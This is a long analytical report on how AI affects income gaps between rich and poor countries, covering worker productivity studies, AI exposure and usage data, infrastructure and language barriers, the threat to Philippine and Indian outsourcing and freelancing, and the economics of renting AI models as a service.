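The people in these experiments already had the job or could do the task. The Filipino support agents spoke English, had an employer with American customers and worked at a computer. Much of the income gap between countries exists because few people in poor countries have jobs like theirs.

Suppose AI assists 50 of every 100 workers in a rich country and makes each of them 15 percent more productive. In a poor country it assists 10 of every 100, but makes each of them 30 percent more productive. If workers within each country start out equally productive, output rises by 7.5 percent in the rich country and 3 percent in the poor one. The gap between the countries widens, even though each assisted worker in the poor country gets twice the percentage gain.

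AI may also replace the workers it now assists. If customer service agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, a company with the same workload needs 13 percent fewer agents. If AI handles the chats alone, the company needs almost none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms could respond to their results either by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace them, but the researchers could not tell from their data which would happen. At Alibaba, customers already reach a chatbot first, and human agents handle only the problems it can't resolve.

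*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) groups workers by their relation to AI instead of their education. In its model, workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, lose income in absolute terms. Workers needed to build AI see their incomes rise more than GDP. Wages for everyone else, including nurses, teachers and managers, rise in line with GDP.

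Competition with AI ties a replaceable worker's wage to the price of AI. Since AI is itself the product of both kinds of worker, this determines their relative pay:

w_C/w_S = (Φ·A)^(1/α)

Here w_C is the wage of the people needed to build AI, w_S is the wage of replaceable workers, A is the productivity of AI development, α is the first group's share of the cost of AI development, and Φ is a constant. If α is one half, doubling A quadruples w_C/w_S. This formula, unlike the skill-premium formula, doesn't include the number of workers in each group, so training more AI engineers would not narrow the gap while AI is still displacing workers.

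Jackson and Kanik model a single economy, but the link between wages and the price of AI has a clear implication for wage gaps between countries. If AI translates a document for $1 anywhere in the world, no translator can charge more for the same quality. A German translator who used to charge $30 and a Kenyan translator who used to charge $3 would both have to charge $1. This would close the wage gap between them by making both poorer.

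### What agents change

The assistant in the customer-support study predated ChatGPT, the Kenyan adviser ran on a 2023 model, and the Argentine participants used a 2025 model. All three tools answered questions or suggested text, and a person did the rest. Agents in late 2026 can often do a day's software work on their own.

The equalising results are the least likely to last, because AI closed most of the gap in Argentina by doing most of the task. Cruces and colleagues found that participants who relied on it heavily produced good answers even when they put in little effort. Employers could respond by hiring less educated people at lower wages, but they may not need workers of either education level if an agent can read the documents and write the reply alone.

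The results that favour stronger people may last longer, because they depend on things AI doesn't do for the user. An agent could order a Kenyan shop's stock and keep its accounts, but the owner would still have to decide what kind of shop to run. Better agents may give better advice on that too, so weaker owners could eventually gain. In education, better models have not removed stronger pupils' advantage so far. The Sierra Leone trial used some of the best models of late 2025, and Google writes that larger gains for weaker pupils "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities".

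In the two-country example, AI agents do more of the skilled work themselves rather than helping skilled workers do it. This favours poor countries as users of AI if the price is low enough. But workers in those countries who sell their services to customers abroad, like the Filipino workers who gained so much from the early assistant, could lose their jobs.

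## How much AI poor countries use, and how well it works there

Even cheap AI helps a country only if people there use it and it works well for them. How much they can use it depends on exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that AI could perform or assist with. Poor countries have less exposure than rich ones and use AI even less than their exposure would suggest.

### Fewer jobs that AI can do

The World Bank estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could assist workers in another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and roughly 19 percent in high-income countries, given that about a third of jobs there are exposed in one way or the other.

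The foreword to the same report gives larger estimates of the share of jobs AI could automate, at less than a tenth in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The second figure is hard to reconcile with 14.2 percent. Part of the difference may come from the cut-off for counting an occupation as exposed, which researchers set after scoring each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do. The World Bank's detailed estimates count about a quarter of all occupations as exposed, while some other studies count half. The foreword may also include jobs that AI would only assist, because these and the jobs it could automate together make up about a third of jobs in rich countries. The detailed figures are safer to use because their method is clear. Either way, the share of jobs that AI could automate is at least three times as large in rich countries.

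Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated exposure for 141 countries. Each country's score is the average of the exposure scores for its occupations, weighted by the share of workers in each. Suppose office jobs score 0.40 and all other jobs 0.15. A country with 60 percent of its workers in office jobs would then score 0.30, and one with 10 percent would score 0.175.

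Luxembourg has the highest exposure score, at 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, at 0.14. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation between countries. That share is 61 percent in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, where almost three-quarters of workers farm. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, because more of them work in offices and shops. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions, because women there more often work on farms.

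The index leaves out China for lack of data. It also assumes that an accountant in Burundi does the same tasks as one in Luxembourg. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) argues that such comparisons understate the gap. In a poor country, the same occupation usually involves fewer tasks suited to AI, and many workers have no computer or internet connection.

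Low exposure to AI protects workers from being replaced, but it also limits how much AI can help them. A language model can't harvest cassava, so it won't replace the farmer or speed up the harvest. A study of job advertisements in 84 economies, cited by the World Bank, found that in high-income countries ChatGPT's release reduced demand for the work AI could most easily replace. The effect elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant.

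The few jobs exposed to AI can contribute a large share of growth. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

Low AI exposure at home also doesn't protect families who depend on relatives working abroad. Tajikistan's exposure score is only 0.22, but in 2024 it received remittances equal to 48 percent of its GDP, mostly from Russia, which scores 0.30. Murugan and colleagues calculate that counting this income raises Tajikistan's exposure to about Russia's level. That probably overstates the danger, because many Tajik migrants do construction and other manual work, which is less exposed than the average Russian job.

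### What the usage data count

Nobody has a complete count of AI use by country. The main sources each measure something different:

| Source | What it counts | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, April 2025 | Share of internet users who use ChatGPT | 25% in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle, 4.7% in lower-middle, 0.7% in low-income | Other AI tools and most use in China; counts some people twice if they have several devices |
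| Mahler and colleagues, May 2025 | Visits to ChatGPT per internet user | High-income countries have nearly 50 times as many as low-income ones | Other AI tools; what people do on each visit |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | Share of working-age people who use any of 19 AI tools | About 20 points higher for each 0.10 of exposure | How much each person uses AI |
| Anthropic, one week in February 2026 | Use of Claude per working-age person | About 12 times as high for each 0.10 of exposure | Every other AI tool |
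| OpenAI, 2025 | Countries' rank by ChatGPT messages per person | The least exposed fifth of countries rank near the bottom | How large the gaps are |

Murugan and colleagues produced the results for the three companies by comparing the companies' data with their own exposure index. Use rises most steeply with exposure in Anthropic's data. If the fitted relationship held across the whole range, people in Luxembourg would use Claude nearly 300 times as much as people in Burundi, although exposure is only 2.6 times as high. But exposure explains almost nothing about use once white-collar employment and national income are taken into account. The data therefore can't show whether people in poor countries use little AI because of the jobs they do or because they are poor.

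In an earlier Anthropic index, from September 2025, a score of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use matches its share of the working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Working-age Singaporeans therefore used Claude about 17 times as much per person as working-age Indians. This probably exaggerates the gap in overall AI use, because Claude is popular with programmers and expensive relative to Indian incomes.

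Microsoft's measure is better for comparing countries because it includes several Chinese and Russian chatbots. Mahler and colleagues report that an earlier version showed less than 10 percent of the working-age population using AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa. The measure counts visits to AI websites and apps, so it may miss people who use an assistant inside a messaging app, which is often the easiest way to reach AI on a cheap phone.

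Measures per internet user leave out everyone who is offline. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries have internet access, so 0.7 percent of internet users is less than 0.2 percent of the population. ChatGPT use per person was well over 100 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones.

### Fast spread but shallow use

AI is reaching poorer countries much faster than earlier technologies did. Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after high-income countries did, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20 years after. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

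The World Bank reports that more than half of the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. About 6.8 billion people live in developing countries, most of them in middle-income ones, while about 1.4 billion live in rich countries. If users were split evenly, someone in a rich country would be about five times as likely to use one of these tools. Earlier technologies followed a similar pattern. Each one arrived sooner than the last, but the gap between countries in how intensively they used it grew.

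The gap between firms looks smaller. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in the United States and six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand.

| Share of firms using AI | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| Chatbots, larger firms | 27% | 51% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 5–19 workers | 8% | 14% |
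| Agents or automated processes, larger firms | 14% | 42% |

Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI about as often as American firms. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 percent used AI, mostly chatbots on phones.

However, the survey covers only registered firms with at least five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The survey also counts a firm as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot for a translation or the whole staff relies on AI every day. The gap between countries is widest in larger firms' use of agents and automation, where AI does more of the work.

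AI use is also concentrated in fewer occupations in middle-income countries. Mahler and colleagues report that computing professionals and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of use there, while use in high-income countries is spread across many more occupations.

### What people need before they can use AI

Fewer than half the people in low-income countries have electricity. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity and 68 percent lacked a consistent internet connection. An AI tutor is of little use in such a school. In the same region, 89 percent of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text.

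About 3.4 billion people don't use mobile internet, but 3.1 billion of them live in places that already have a signal, so building more phone masts would solve only a small part of the problem. Two reasons people stay offline are cost and a lack of digital skills. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte data package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget, and food already takes about 60 percent. In 2023, less than 5 percent of people in these countries used basic digital services such as email and web search, according to Mahler and colleagues.

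Low-income countries also have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, but this matters less for everyday use than unreliable electricity does. A clinic in Malawi can use a model that runs in Ireland, but it still needs a steady power supply, which is harder to import.

Governments also need usable records. Many keep their information in scanned documents, old computer systems and the memories of their staff, so AI has nothing orderly to search or learn from. In a World Bank survey, governments most often named data quality and availability as the obstacle to using AI in their own offices.

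Firms with better-than-median management practices, such as setting targets and checking whether staff meet them, were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. This doesn't prove that good management causes adoption, because successful firms may be able to afford both. But the result fits the Kenyan trial, in which an AI adviser helped only the owners whose businesses were already doing well.

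### Failures outside the training setting

AI may work badly even for people who have electricity, a phone and the right skills. The patterns a model learns from its training data may not hold in their country. The Nigerian medical tool mentioned earlier, for example, recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned the habits of doctors in rich countries.

Differences between patients can also make a tool less accurate. Researchers at Oxford trained a model on British hospital records to identify patients who might have COVID-19, and it performed much worse at two hospitals in Vietnam. In Uganda, Louis Kamulegeya and colleagues tested a skin-diagnosis app on 123 images of patients with dark skin. It diagnosed 17 percent of them correctly, compared with about 70 percent for images of light skin, which its developer had used to train it.

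Local conditions can also make AI tools fail. In Thai clinics, Google tested a tool that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting was unlike that in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours. Specialists were far away, so when the tool rejected a photograph, nurses read the patient's written history and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease. Some of these patients may therefore have gone without a proper examination.

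AI can also be worse than the method it would replace. In Bangladesh, an algorithm that used mobile phone records to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods.

Language is the most widespread problem. In tests of large language models, accuracy averaged about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. Developers can train a model well only in languages with plenty of digital text. Swedish and Catalan have enough, but Hausa does not, despite its 94 million speakers in Nigeria. Dialects have even less text. When researchers replaced one key word in each formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94 to about 65 percent.

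Most of these tests used older models. Models from late 2026 are much more capable and probably handle Hausa better, but better general ability won't improve the lighting in a clinic or teach a model what skin diseases look like in Uganda, so developers have to test a tool where people will use it.

### Adapting AI to local conditions

Developers can fix many of these failures without building a new model. The cheapest method is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of local documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. Buenos Aires used retrieval to upgrade its WhatsApp chatbot, Boti, so that it could guide residents through more than 1,300 government procedures. But retrieval works only if the underlying model can handle the user's language.

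Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model itself. Developers continue training it on a smaller set of local examples. A Kenyan health service fine-tuned Meta's Llama model to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili. A small fine-tuned model also beat a far larger general one at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter.

Building a model from scratch costs far more. The Indian government let the company Sarvam AI use more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched two models trained entirely in India.

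Adapted models can also be small enough to run without some of the infrastructure that poor countries lack. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of parameters (the values that store what a model has learned) needed to perform about as well as the first ChatGPT fell from 540 billion to 3.8 billion. A model of that size can run on a good phone without an internet connection. Such phones are too expensive for many people in low-income countries, though a village health worker could share one.

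Private developers may neglect such tools because poor users bring in little revenue. The World Bank therefore wants governments to open their data, provide computing power and buy tools that work offline.

### Unequal use in the two-country example

In the earlier two-country example, AI that did skilled work itself and cost nothing narrowed the income gap when both countries used 0.5 units of it per person. The table keeps the North's use at 0.5 and varies the South's.

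| South's use of AI per person | South's income gain | Income ratio, North to South (1.80 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.93 |
| 0.05 | +19% | 2.47 |
| 0.10 | +36% | 2.16 |
| 0.19 | +63% | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | +150% | 1.17 |

At 0.1 units, the South uses a fifth as much AI as the North, which is close to the gap in ChatGPT use between middle-income and high-income countries. The South's income rises by 36 percent, but the ratio also rises, from 1.80 to 2.16. The top row is more realistic for low-income countries, where the gap in use is much larger.

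The ratio was also exactly 2.16 when AI only doubled what each skilled worker produced. The two results match because each country now uses AI in proportion to its skilled workers, who are half of the workforce in the North and a tenth in the South. When AI is used in this proportion, AI that could do skilled work anywhere widens the gap as much as AI that only helps professionals. In the usage data, countries with few white-collar workers use little AI, so this seems to be roughly what is happening today.

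The less useful AI is in the South, the more of it the South has to use to keep the ratio from rising. If AI were only half as useful there, the South would have to use 74 percent as much as the North, instead of 37 percent.

### Does useful AI bring its own complements?

An optimist could reply that low use won't last, because many more people might pay for an internet connection if it gave them medical advice, tutoring and translation. As AI improves, demand for phones, data and electricity should grow, and companies should respond by supplying more.

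This is plausible for things people buy themselves. After Kenya removed its 16 percent tax on mobile handsets in 2009, purchases rose 200 percent, according to a study by Deloitte and the mobile operators' trade association. The association had an interest in the result, and phones were spreading quickly anyway, but people clearly wanted them enough to buy many more at a lower price. The 3.1 billion people who have a signal but don't use it could respond to AI the same way if data became cheap enough. AI also reduces the skills they need, because someone who can't read can ask a question aloud on an ordinary phone call.

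The argument is much weaker for electricity. In many developing countries, state-owned companies have to sell power to rural households for less than it costs to supply, and governments are slow to make up the difference. Each extra unit sold adds to the companies' losses, so they limit the hours of supply. If AI made villagers want more electricity, the companies would have even more reason to ration it.

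Schools, hospital records and well-run ministries also respond slowly to demand, because they depend on public money and years of work. Even private firms can be slow to reorganise around a new technology. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to change their layouts and how they organised work. AI agents might speed up reorganisation by writing software and converting old records, but someone still has to decide how a clinic or shop should change.

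Some firms lack only information about how to use AI. In an experiment with start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, firms that learned how others had used AI successfully were 44 percent more likely to adopt it, and their revenues almost doubled. These were ambitious young companies in a business support programme, so a market trader would probably gain much less. But showing firms what has worked for others costs far less than building a power grid, and governments could start now.

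## Whether AI takes over the services that poor countries export

Call centres, back offices and software firms let educated workers in poor countries sell services to customers in rich countries without emigrating. The work pays better than most local jobs and brings in foreign currency. But it consists mostly of talking to customers, handling records and writing code, which AI does well.

The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) reports that India has about 36 percent of the global market and that its industry employs more than four million people. Nasscom, the Indian industry's association, put the country's technology exports at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025. The industry's jobs make up only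 about 4 percent of employment in the Philippines and less than 1 percent in India. But the Philippine industry produces 7 to 11 percent of the country's GDP, so losing it would hurt far more people than it employs.

### How AI could move work in either direction

AI can do all of an offshore worker's job, or so much of it that the client moves the rest back to its own country. Suppose an American company has 100 support agents in Manila, each costing $30,000 a year less than an American would. The company saves $3 million a year and spends $1 million of that on running a centre abroad. If AI takes over 80 percent of the work, the remaining 20 agents save only $600,000, which is less than the centre costs. The company then cuts 80 of the jobs and moves the other 20 to the United States.

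AI can also send more work abroad by helping offshore workers produce more for the same pay. The AI assistant in the customer-support experiment raised the productivity of a largely Filipino workforce by 15 percent. If clients get the whole gain as lower prices, employment is multiplied by 1.15^(ε−1), where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which clients buy more support when its price falls by one percent. Employment rises by 15 percent if ε is 2 and falls by 7 percent if ε is 0.5.

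Translation software removes language barriers too, though this helps some poor countries at the expense of others. A Japanese company could hire Filipinos who speak no Japanese. An American company could hire Ethiopians who speak little English, which would make the English of Filipinos and Indians less valuable.

IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which people either do routine knowledge work or solve the problems that routine workers can't. In this model, basic AI does routine work, so the ablest people in emerging economies move up to problem-solving, and their countries may even start to export it. Advanced AI instead solves problems in rich countries, where the data centres are, which increases demand for routine workers abroad. This second result is hard to reconcile with AI agents that already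 do routine work well, because people would keep such work only at wages low enough to compete with AI.

### The cost of resolving one support chat

Human and AI customer support by chat are easy to compare on price because AI companies charge by the conversation. Philippine firms earn about $21,000 a year per worker, which has to cover wages, offices and profit. If each worker works 1,800 hours a year, clients pay about $11.70 an hour. Agents in the customer-support experiment resolved about two technical problems an hour, so each problem would cost the client about $5.85 at this rate. The American software company Intercom has charged $0.99 for each problem its AI agent resolves, and Salesforce launched a rival product in 2024 at $2 per conversation.

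The table shows how little an offshore firm would have to charge to match those prices on problems that AI can resolve alone.

| Problems a person resolves per hour | Person's cost per problem | Yearly charge per worker that matches AI at $0.99 | Yearly charge that matches AI at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.85 | $3,600 | $7,200 |
| 6 | $1.95 | $10,700 | $21,600 |
| 12 | $0.97 | $21,400 | $43,200 |

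At today's average of $21,000 a year, a person has to resolve about 12 problems an hour to be cheaper than the $0.99 service, and about six to be cheaper than the $2 service. That average includes programmers and other better-paid staff, so a call-centre agent may cost clients somewhat less. To match the $0.99 service, a firm whose agents resolve two problems an hour would still have to cut its charge to $3,600 a year per agent, which is probably less than an agent's pay alone. An AI assistant wouldn't make these agents competitive either, since it would have to make them almost six times as fast.

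AI doesn't resolve every problem, though, and a failed attempt has its own cost, because a person must start again with an annoyed customer. Let r be the share of problems AI resolves, c the person's cost per problem, p the price of AI when it succeeds, and d the extra cost of a failure. Trying AI first saves money if:

r · (c − p) > (1 − r) · d

With c at $5.85, p at $0.99 and d, the cost of a failure, at $1, AI has to resolve only 17 percent of problems to pay for itself. If d is $50, because some customers leave for good, it has to resolve 91 percent. Reliability therefore matters more here than Filipino wages. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that AI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, but its chief executive later admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again.

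### Jobs and revenue in India and the Philippines

Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million, The Straits Times reports, though by this arithmetic call centres there should be shrinking. Their clients may be slow to change suppliers, or AI may still fail too often on the problems that human agents handle. Growth in demand may also have created more jobs than AI removed.

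The industry does expect slower growth. It once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million. The old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year. The new best case requires about 4 percent, close to the 3.7 percent the industry achieved in 2025, so much of the downgrade may correct an unrealistic plan. Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports that the industry forecasts 2028 revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion, or growth of roughly 3 to 8 percent a year. At the top of that range, revenue would grow about twice as fast as jobs. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, sees job growth already slowing while export revenue keeps rising.

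In India, the five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is about 1 percent of their combined workforce. They had added only 3,097 in the same months of 2025, mainly because the largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), was laying off nearly 20,000 people.

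New graduates made up most of the increase, unlike at the American firms that adopted AI and cut junior hiring. Infosys hired 8,000 graduates in six months and plans to hire 20,000 over the full year. Staff with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support are faring worse. A recruitment executive told Business Standard that companies are laying off more of them than they replace, because AI is reducing routine work.

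TCS's revenue in the quarter to September was $7.64 billion, only 2.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). About a tenth of revenue at both TCS and Infosys now comes from work the companies label as AI. This work could be the start of a new export, but with total revenue growing so slowly, much of it has probably replaced older work for the same clients.

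Headcount and revenue are still rising at similar rates. This may be because AI has not yet changed how much each worker produces, or because clients are taking the gains through lower prices. If AI makes a programmer 15 percent more productive and clients negotiate prices down by 13 percent, revenue per worker stays about the same. *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (Business Standard, 2026) lists AI-led pressure on prices among the causes of weak demand. However, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that profit margins have held up, at 24 percent for TCS and 21 percent for Infosys. The companies are evidently keeping some of the savings from AI or finding savings elsewhere.

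### Freelancers have lost more

Online freelancing should react to AI sooner than large outsourcing contracts, because a client can stop hiring from one day to the next. The work flows mainly from rich countries to poor ones. On Freelancer.com, 28 percent of freelancers in a 2019 sample were from India, and most employers were in rich countries, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

Betai and Chen studied one large platform from January 2022 to December 2024. They asked a GPT model to rate how well AI could do the work behind each of more than 2,700 skills, then compared highly rated skills with others before and after ChatGPT's release. For a skill with average exposure to AI, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 percent and their total value by about 43 percent. (One of their slides gives the fall in value as 53 percent, but that doesn't match the regression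 behind it.) They found no significant effect on freelancers in rich countries.

Freelancers who stayed on the platform won 37 percent fewer jobs, but each job paid 41 percent more, so their earnings didn't change measurably. The number of active workers dropped by 35 percent, and the losses fell on those who left or could no longer find work. The most successful 1 percent of freelancers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

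This is the strongest evidence that AI is taking exports from poor countries, but the exact figures are shaky. They compare exposed skills with a hypothetical skill that AI can't do at all, and the real skills closest to it include flash mobs and MySpace. Some of the exposure ratings are also odd. The old programming language COBOL scores 2.8 out of 10, although AI writes it competently. If clients moved spending from exposed skills to safer ones, the method would also count that shift as a loss twice.

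Other studies find smaller effects in the same direction. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a study in which job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent, relative to manual-intensive work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study in which writers in exposed occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. In another, translators lost work up to October 2023, while web developers gained it.

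Web developers may not have kept that advantage. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared job posts on the platform Upwork with what people ask ChatGPT to do. Web development's share of posts fell by 2 percentage points in the year to the first half of 2026, more than any other category, although mobile development gained 2.3 points. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted a pattern of substitution, losing share if people often used ChatGPT for them and gaining share if they did not. Chin and colleagues emphasise the 20 exceptions, which suggest that other forces also affect demand. However, the comparison is only descriptive, and the researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which have a commercial interest in the subject.

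Freelancers can't protect themselves from AI by refusing to use it, because their clients could still use it instead of hiring them. The 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* work with the same tools that could replace them. In a market with far more workers than jobs, a freelancer who works faster with AI may have to charge less.

### Separating AI from interest rates and politics

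*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates AI's effect from the post-pandemic slump in technology hiring better than any other study. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft service, when GitHub launched the coding assistant Copilot for companies in January 2023. Large firms tend to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot existed. Firms with early reviews were therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

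A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for review, and it hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. For firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, this implies a 29 percent fall in technical hiring. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change. The firms did not lay off more people.

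Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024 whether or not they had Copilot. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that drop to Copilot, depending on how far its effect extends beyond the firms they could measure it for. At least half therefore had other causes, such as interest rates, earlier overhiring, tax changes or other AI tools. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which might prefer a small number.)

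The study also looked for a shift of hiring to India, where most of these firms have staff. It estimates that hiring fell by about 6 percent there and 3 percent at home, but the margin of error for India runs from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of 36 percent. The results therefore neither support nor rule out the idea that AI sends programming work abroad.

The World Bank has more direct evidence from South Asia, from job advertisements by about 196,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, monthly listings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace. The drop was larger at foreign multinationals and at suppliers to foreign customers than at purely local firms. This pattern fits a loss of export work, but the firms with foreign ties also adopted AI faster and depend more on the American economy.

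Politics could reduce offshore jobs even if AI did not. The US Congress is considering the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which, like proposals from the US communications regulator, would discourage companies from moving customer support abroad. The Straits Times notes that clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. Stricter US visa policy has already pushed Indian IT companies to hire more subcontractors in the United States, which raises their costs.

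All the studies with a credible comparison group use data that ends by mid-2025, when AI mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents that finish a day's software work without help could have a much larger effect. The only data for 2026 are company and industry totals, which show slow growth but not what growth would have been without AI.

### Exports from the AI supply chain

AI also creates exports. The World Bank reports that goods used to build and run AI, such as chips, servers and other electronics, rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these goods. The largest developing exporters are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. None is a low-income country, and none is in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

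Export totals exaggerate what these countries earn. If a Mexican factory imports $270,000 of chips and other parts and sells the finished servers for $300,000, Mexico exports $300,000 but adds only $30,000 of value. The most profitable steps, such as chip design, mostly happen elsewhere.

The work does reach people whom office AI doesn't help, including factory, construction and mine workers. Compared with rich countries, developing countries other than China have a larger share of the supply chain's job advertisements for medium-skilled work and a smaller share for cloud computing and AI development. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) finds the same division in services, where companies send data labelling and checking to poorer countries and keep better-paid work such as product design in rich ones.

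Start-ups could offer graduates better jobs. The World Bank counted more than 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries, of which 72 percent adapt existing technology for other businesses and fewer than 1 percent try to advance AI itself. A programmer in Bangalore who loses a software maintenance job might find work at one of these start-ups. A call-centre agent in Manila has fewer options, because most of the new factory jobs are in other countries and most of the new office jobs require technical training.

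## What changes when a few firms sell AI as a service

In most older models of technology and growth, a firm in a poor country buys or copies a machine and then owns it. A frontier AI model instead stays on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers pay by the month or by the amount of text they process. The seller can replace the model, raise the price or cut a customer off. Several assumptions of the older growth models therefore fail, and these failures don't all move the income gap between countries in the same direction.

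### Nobody can copy a rented model

Acemoglu and Zilibotti assume that the South copies Northern machines without paying the inventors, who therefore have no reason to design machines for Southern workers. A local company makes each copied machine and charges a monopoly price for it. Copying therefore doesn't make the machines cheap for Southern firms, but the profit stays in the country.

People who reach a model only through an app or a website can't copy it. Rival developers can partly imitate it by training their own models on its answers, but a shop or a hospital has to pay to use it. Acemoglu and Zilibotti considered a similar case where the South enforces foreign patents. Inventors then earn money in the South and develop technology that suits it better, but the South pays more for that technology. Acemoglu and Zilibotti could not say whether the South would gain overall. They also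 found a prisoner's dilemma, because each Southern country would like to keep copying while the others pay for suitable technology. A metered service removes the dilemma, since no country can use it without paying.

The earlier example, with one skilled worker for every unskilled worker in the North and one for every ten in the South, shows roughly how large the effects are. In the model, firms spend a third of the value of their output on machines, and two-thirds of that is profit for whoever controls the design. If the profit goes abroad, the South loses 22 percent of its output, or a quarter of what it has left after the cost of making the machines. In return, inventors shift towards machines for unskilled workers. The table compares the result with free copying, holding the total number of machine types constant.

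| Size of the South's market for inventors | Southern output | Southern income after paying inventors |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the North's | +4% | −22% |
| The same as the North's | +22% | −9% |

The South loses in both cases, though these figures are too pessimistic about the long run. In the model, a larger market also leads inventors to develop more machines of every kind, which raises growth everywhere. The model also overstates the payments because it treats all capital as patented machinery, while poor countries spend far less than a fifth of their output on AI.

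The comparison between the rows is more useful than the losses themselves. A country gets better-suited technology in proportion to what its market is worth, but it pays the markup however small that market is. A developer that earns a lot in India has a reason to improve its model's Hindi, but if it earns almost nothing in Burundi, it has little reason to improve the model's Kirundi, even though customers there may still pay the full price. Charging for AI therefore weakens the argument that inventors neglect the South, but mainly for large middle-income countries.

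### GDP can rise while residents receive little

Many older models also assume that a country's people own the capital used there, so a machine raises their income by as much as it raises output, minus the cost of the machine. With rented AI, how much of the added output becomes income for the country's people depends on where the servers are and who owns them.

Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion, all of it earned by its residents. AI raises its firms' output by $10 billion a year, and the firms pay $6 billion a year to use the AI. If the AI runs in a data centre inside the country, the data centre spends $0.4 billion of that on local electricity and $0.2 billion on local wages, and its owner keeps the remaining $5.4 billion.

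| $ billion | Added by firms that use AI, after the AI bill | Added by the data centre and power station | GDP | Profit sent abroad | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI runs abroad | 104 | 0 | 104 | 0 | 104 |
| AI runs in the country, foreign owner | 104 | 6 | 110 | 5.4 | 104.6 |
| AI runs in the country, local owner | 104 | 6 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

When the AI runs abroad, the $6 billion pays for an imported service, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. GDP and GNI are then equal, and the accounts don't show that more than half of what AI added went to foreigners. When a foreign company builds a data centre in the country, GDP rises by another $6 billion, but residents' income rises by only $0.6 billion.

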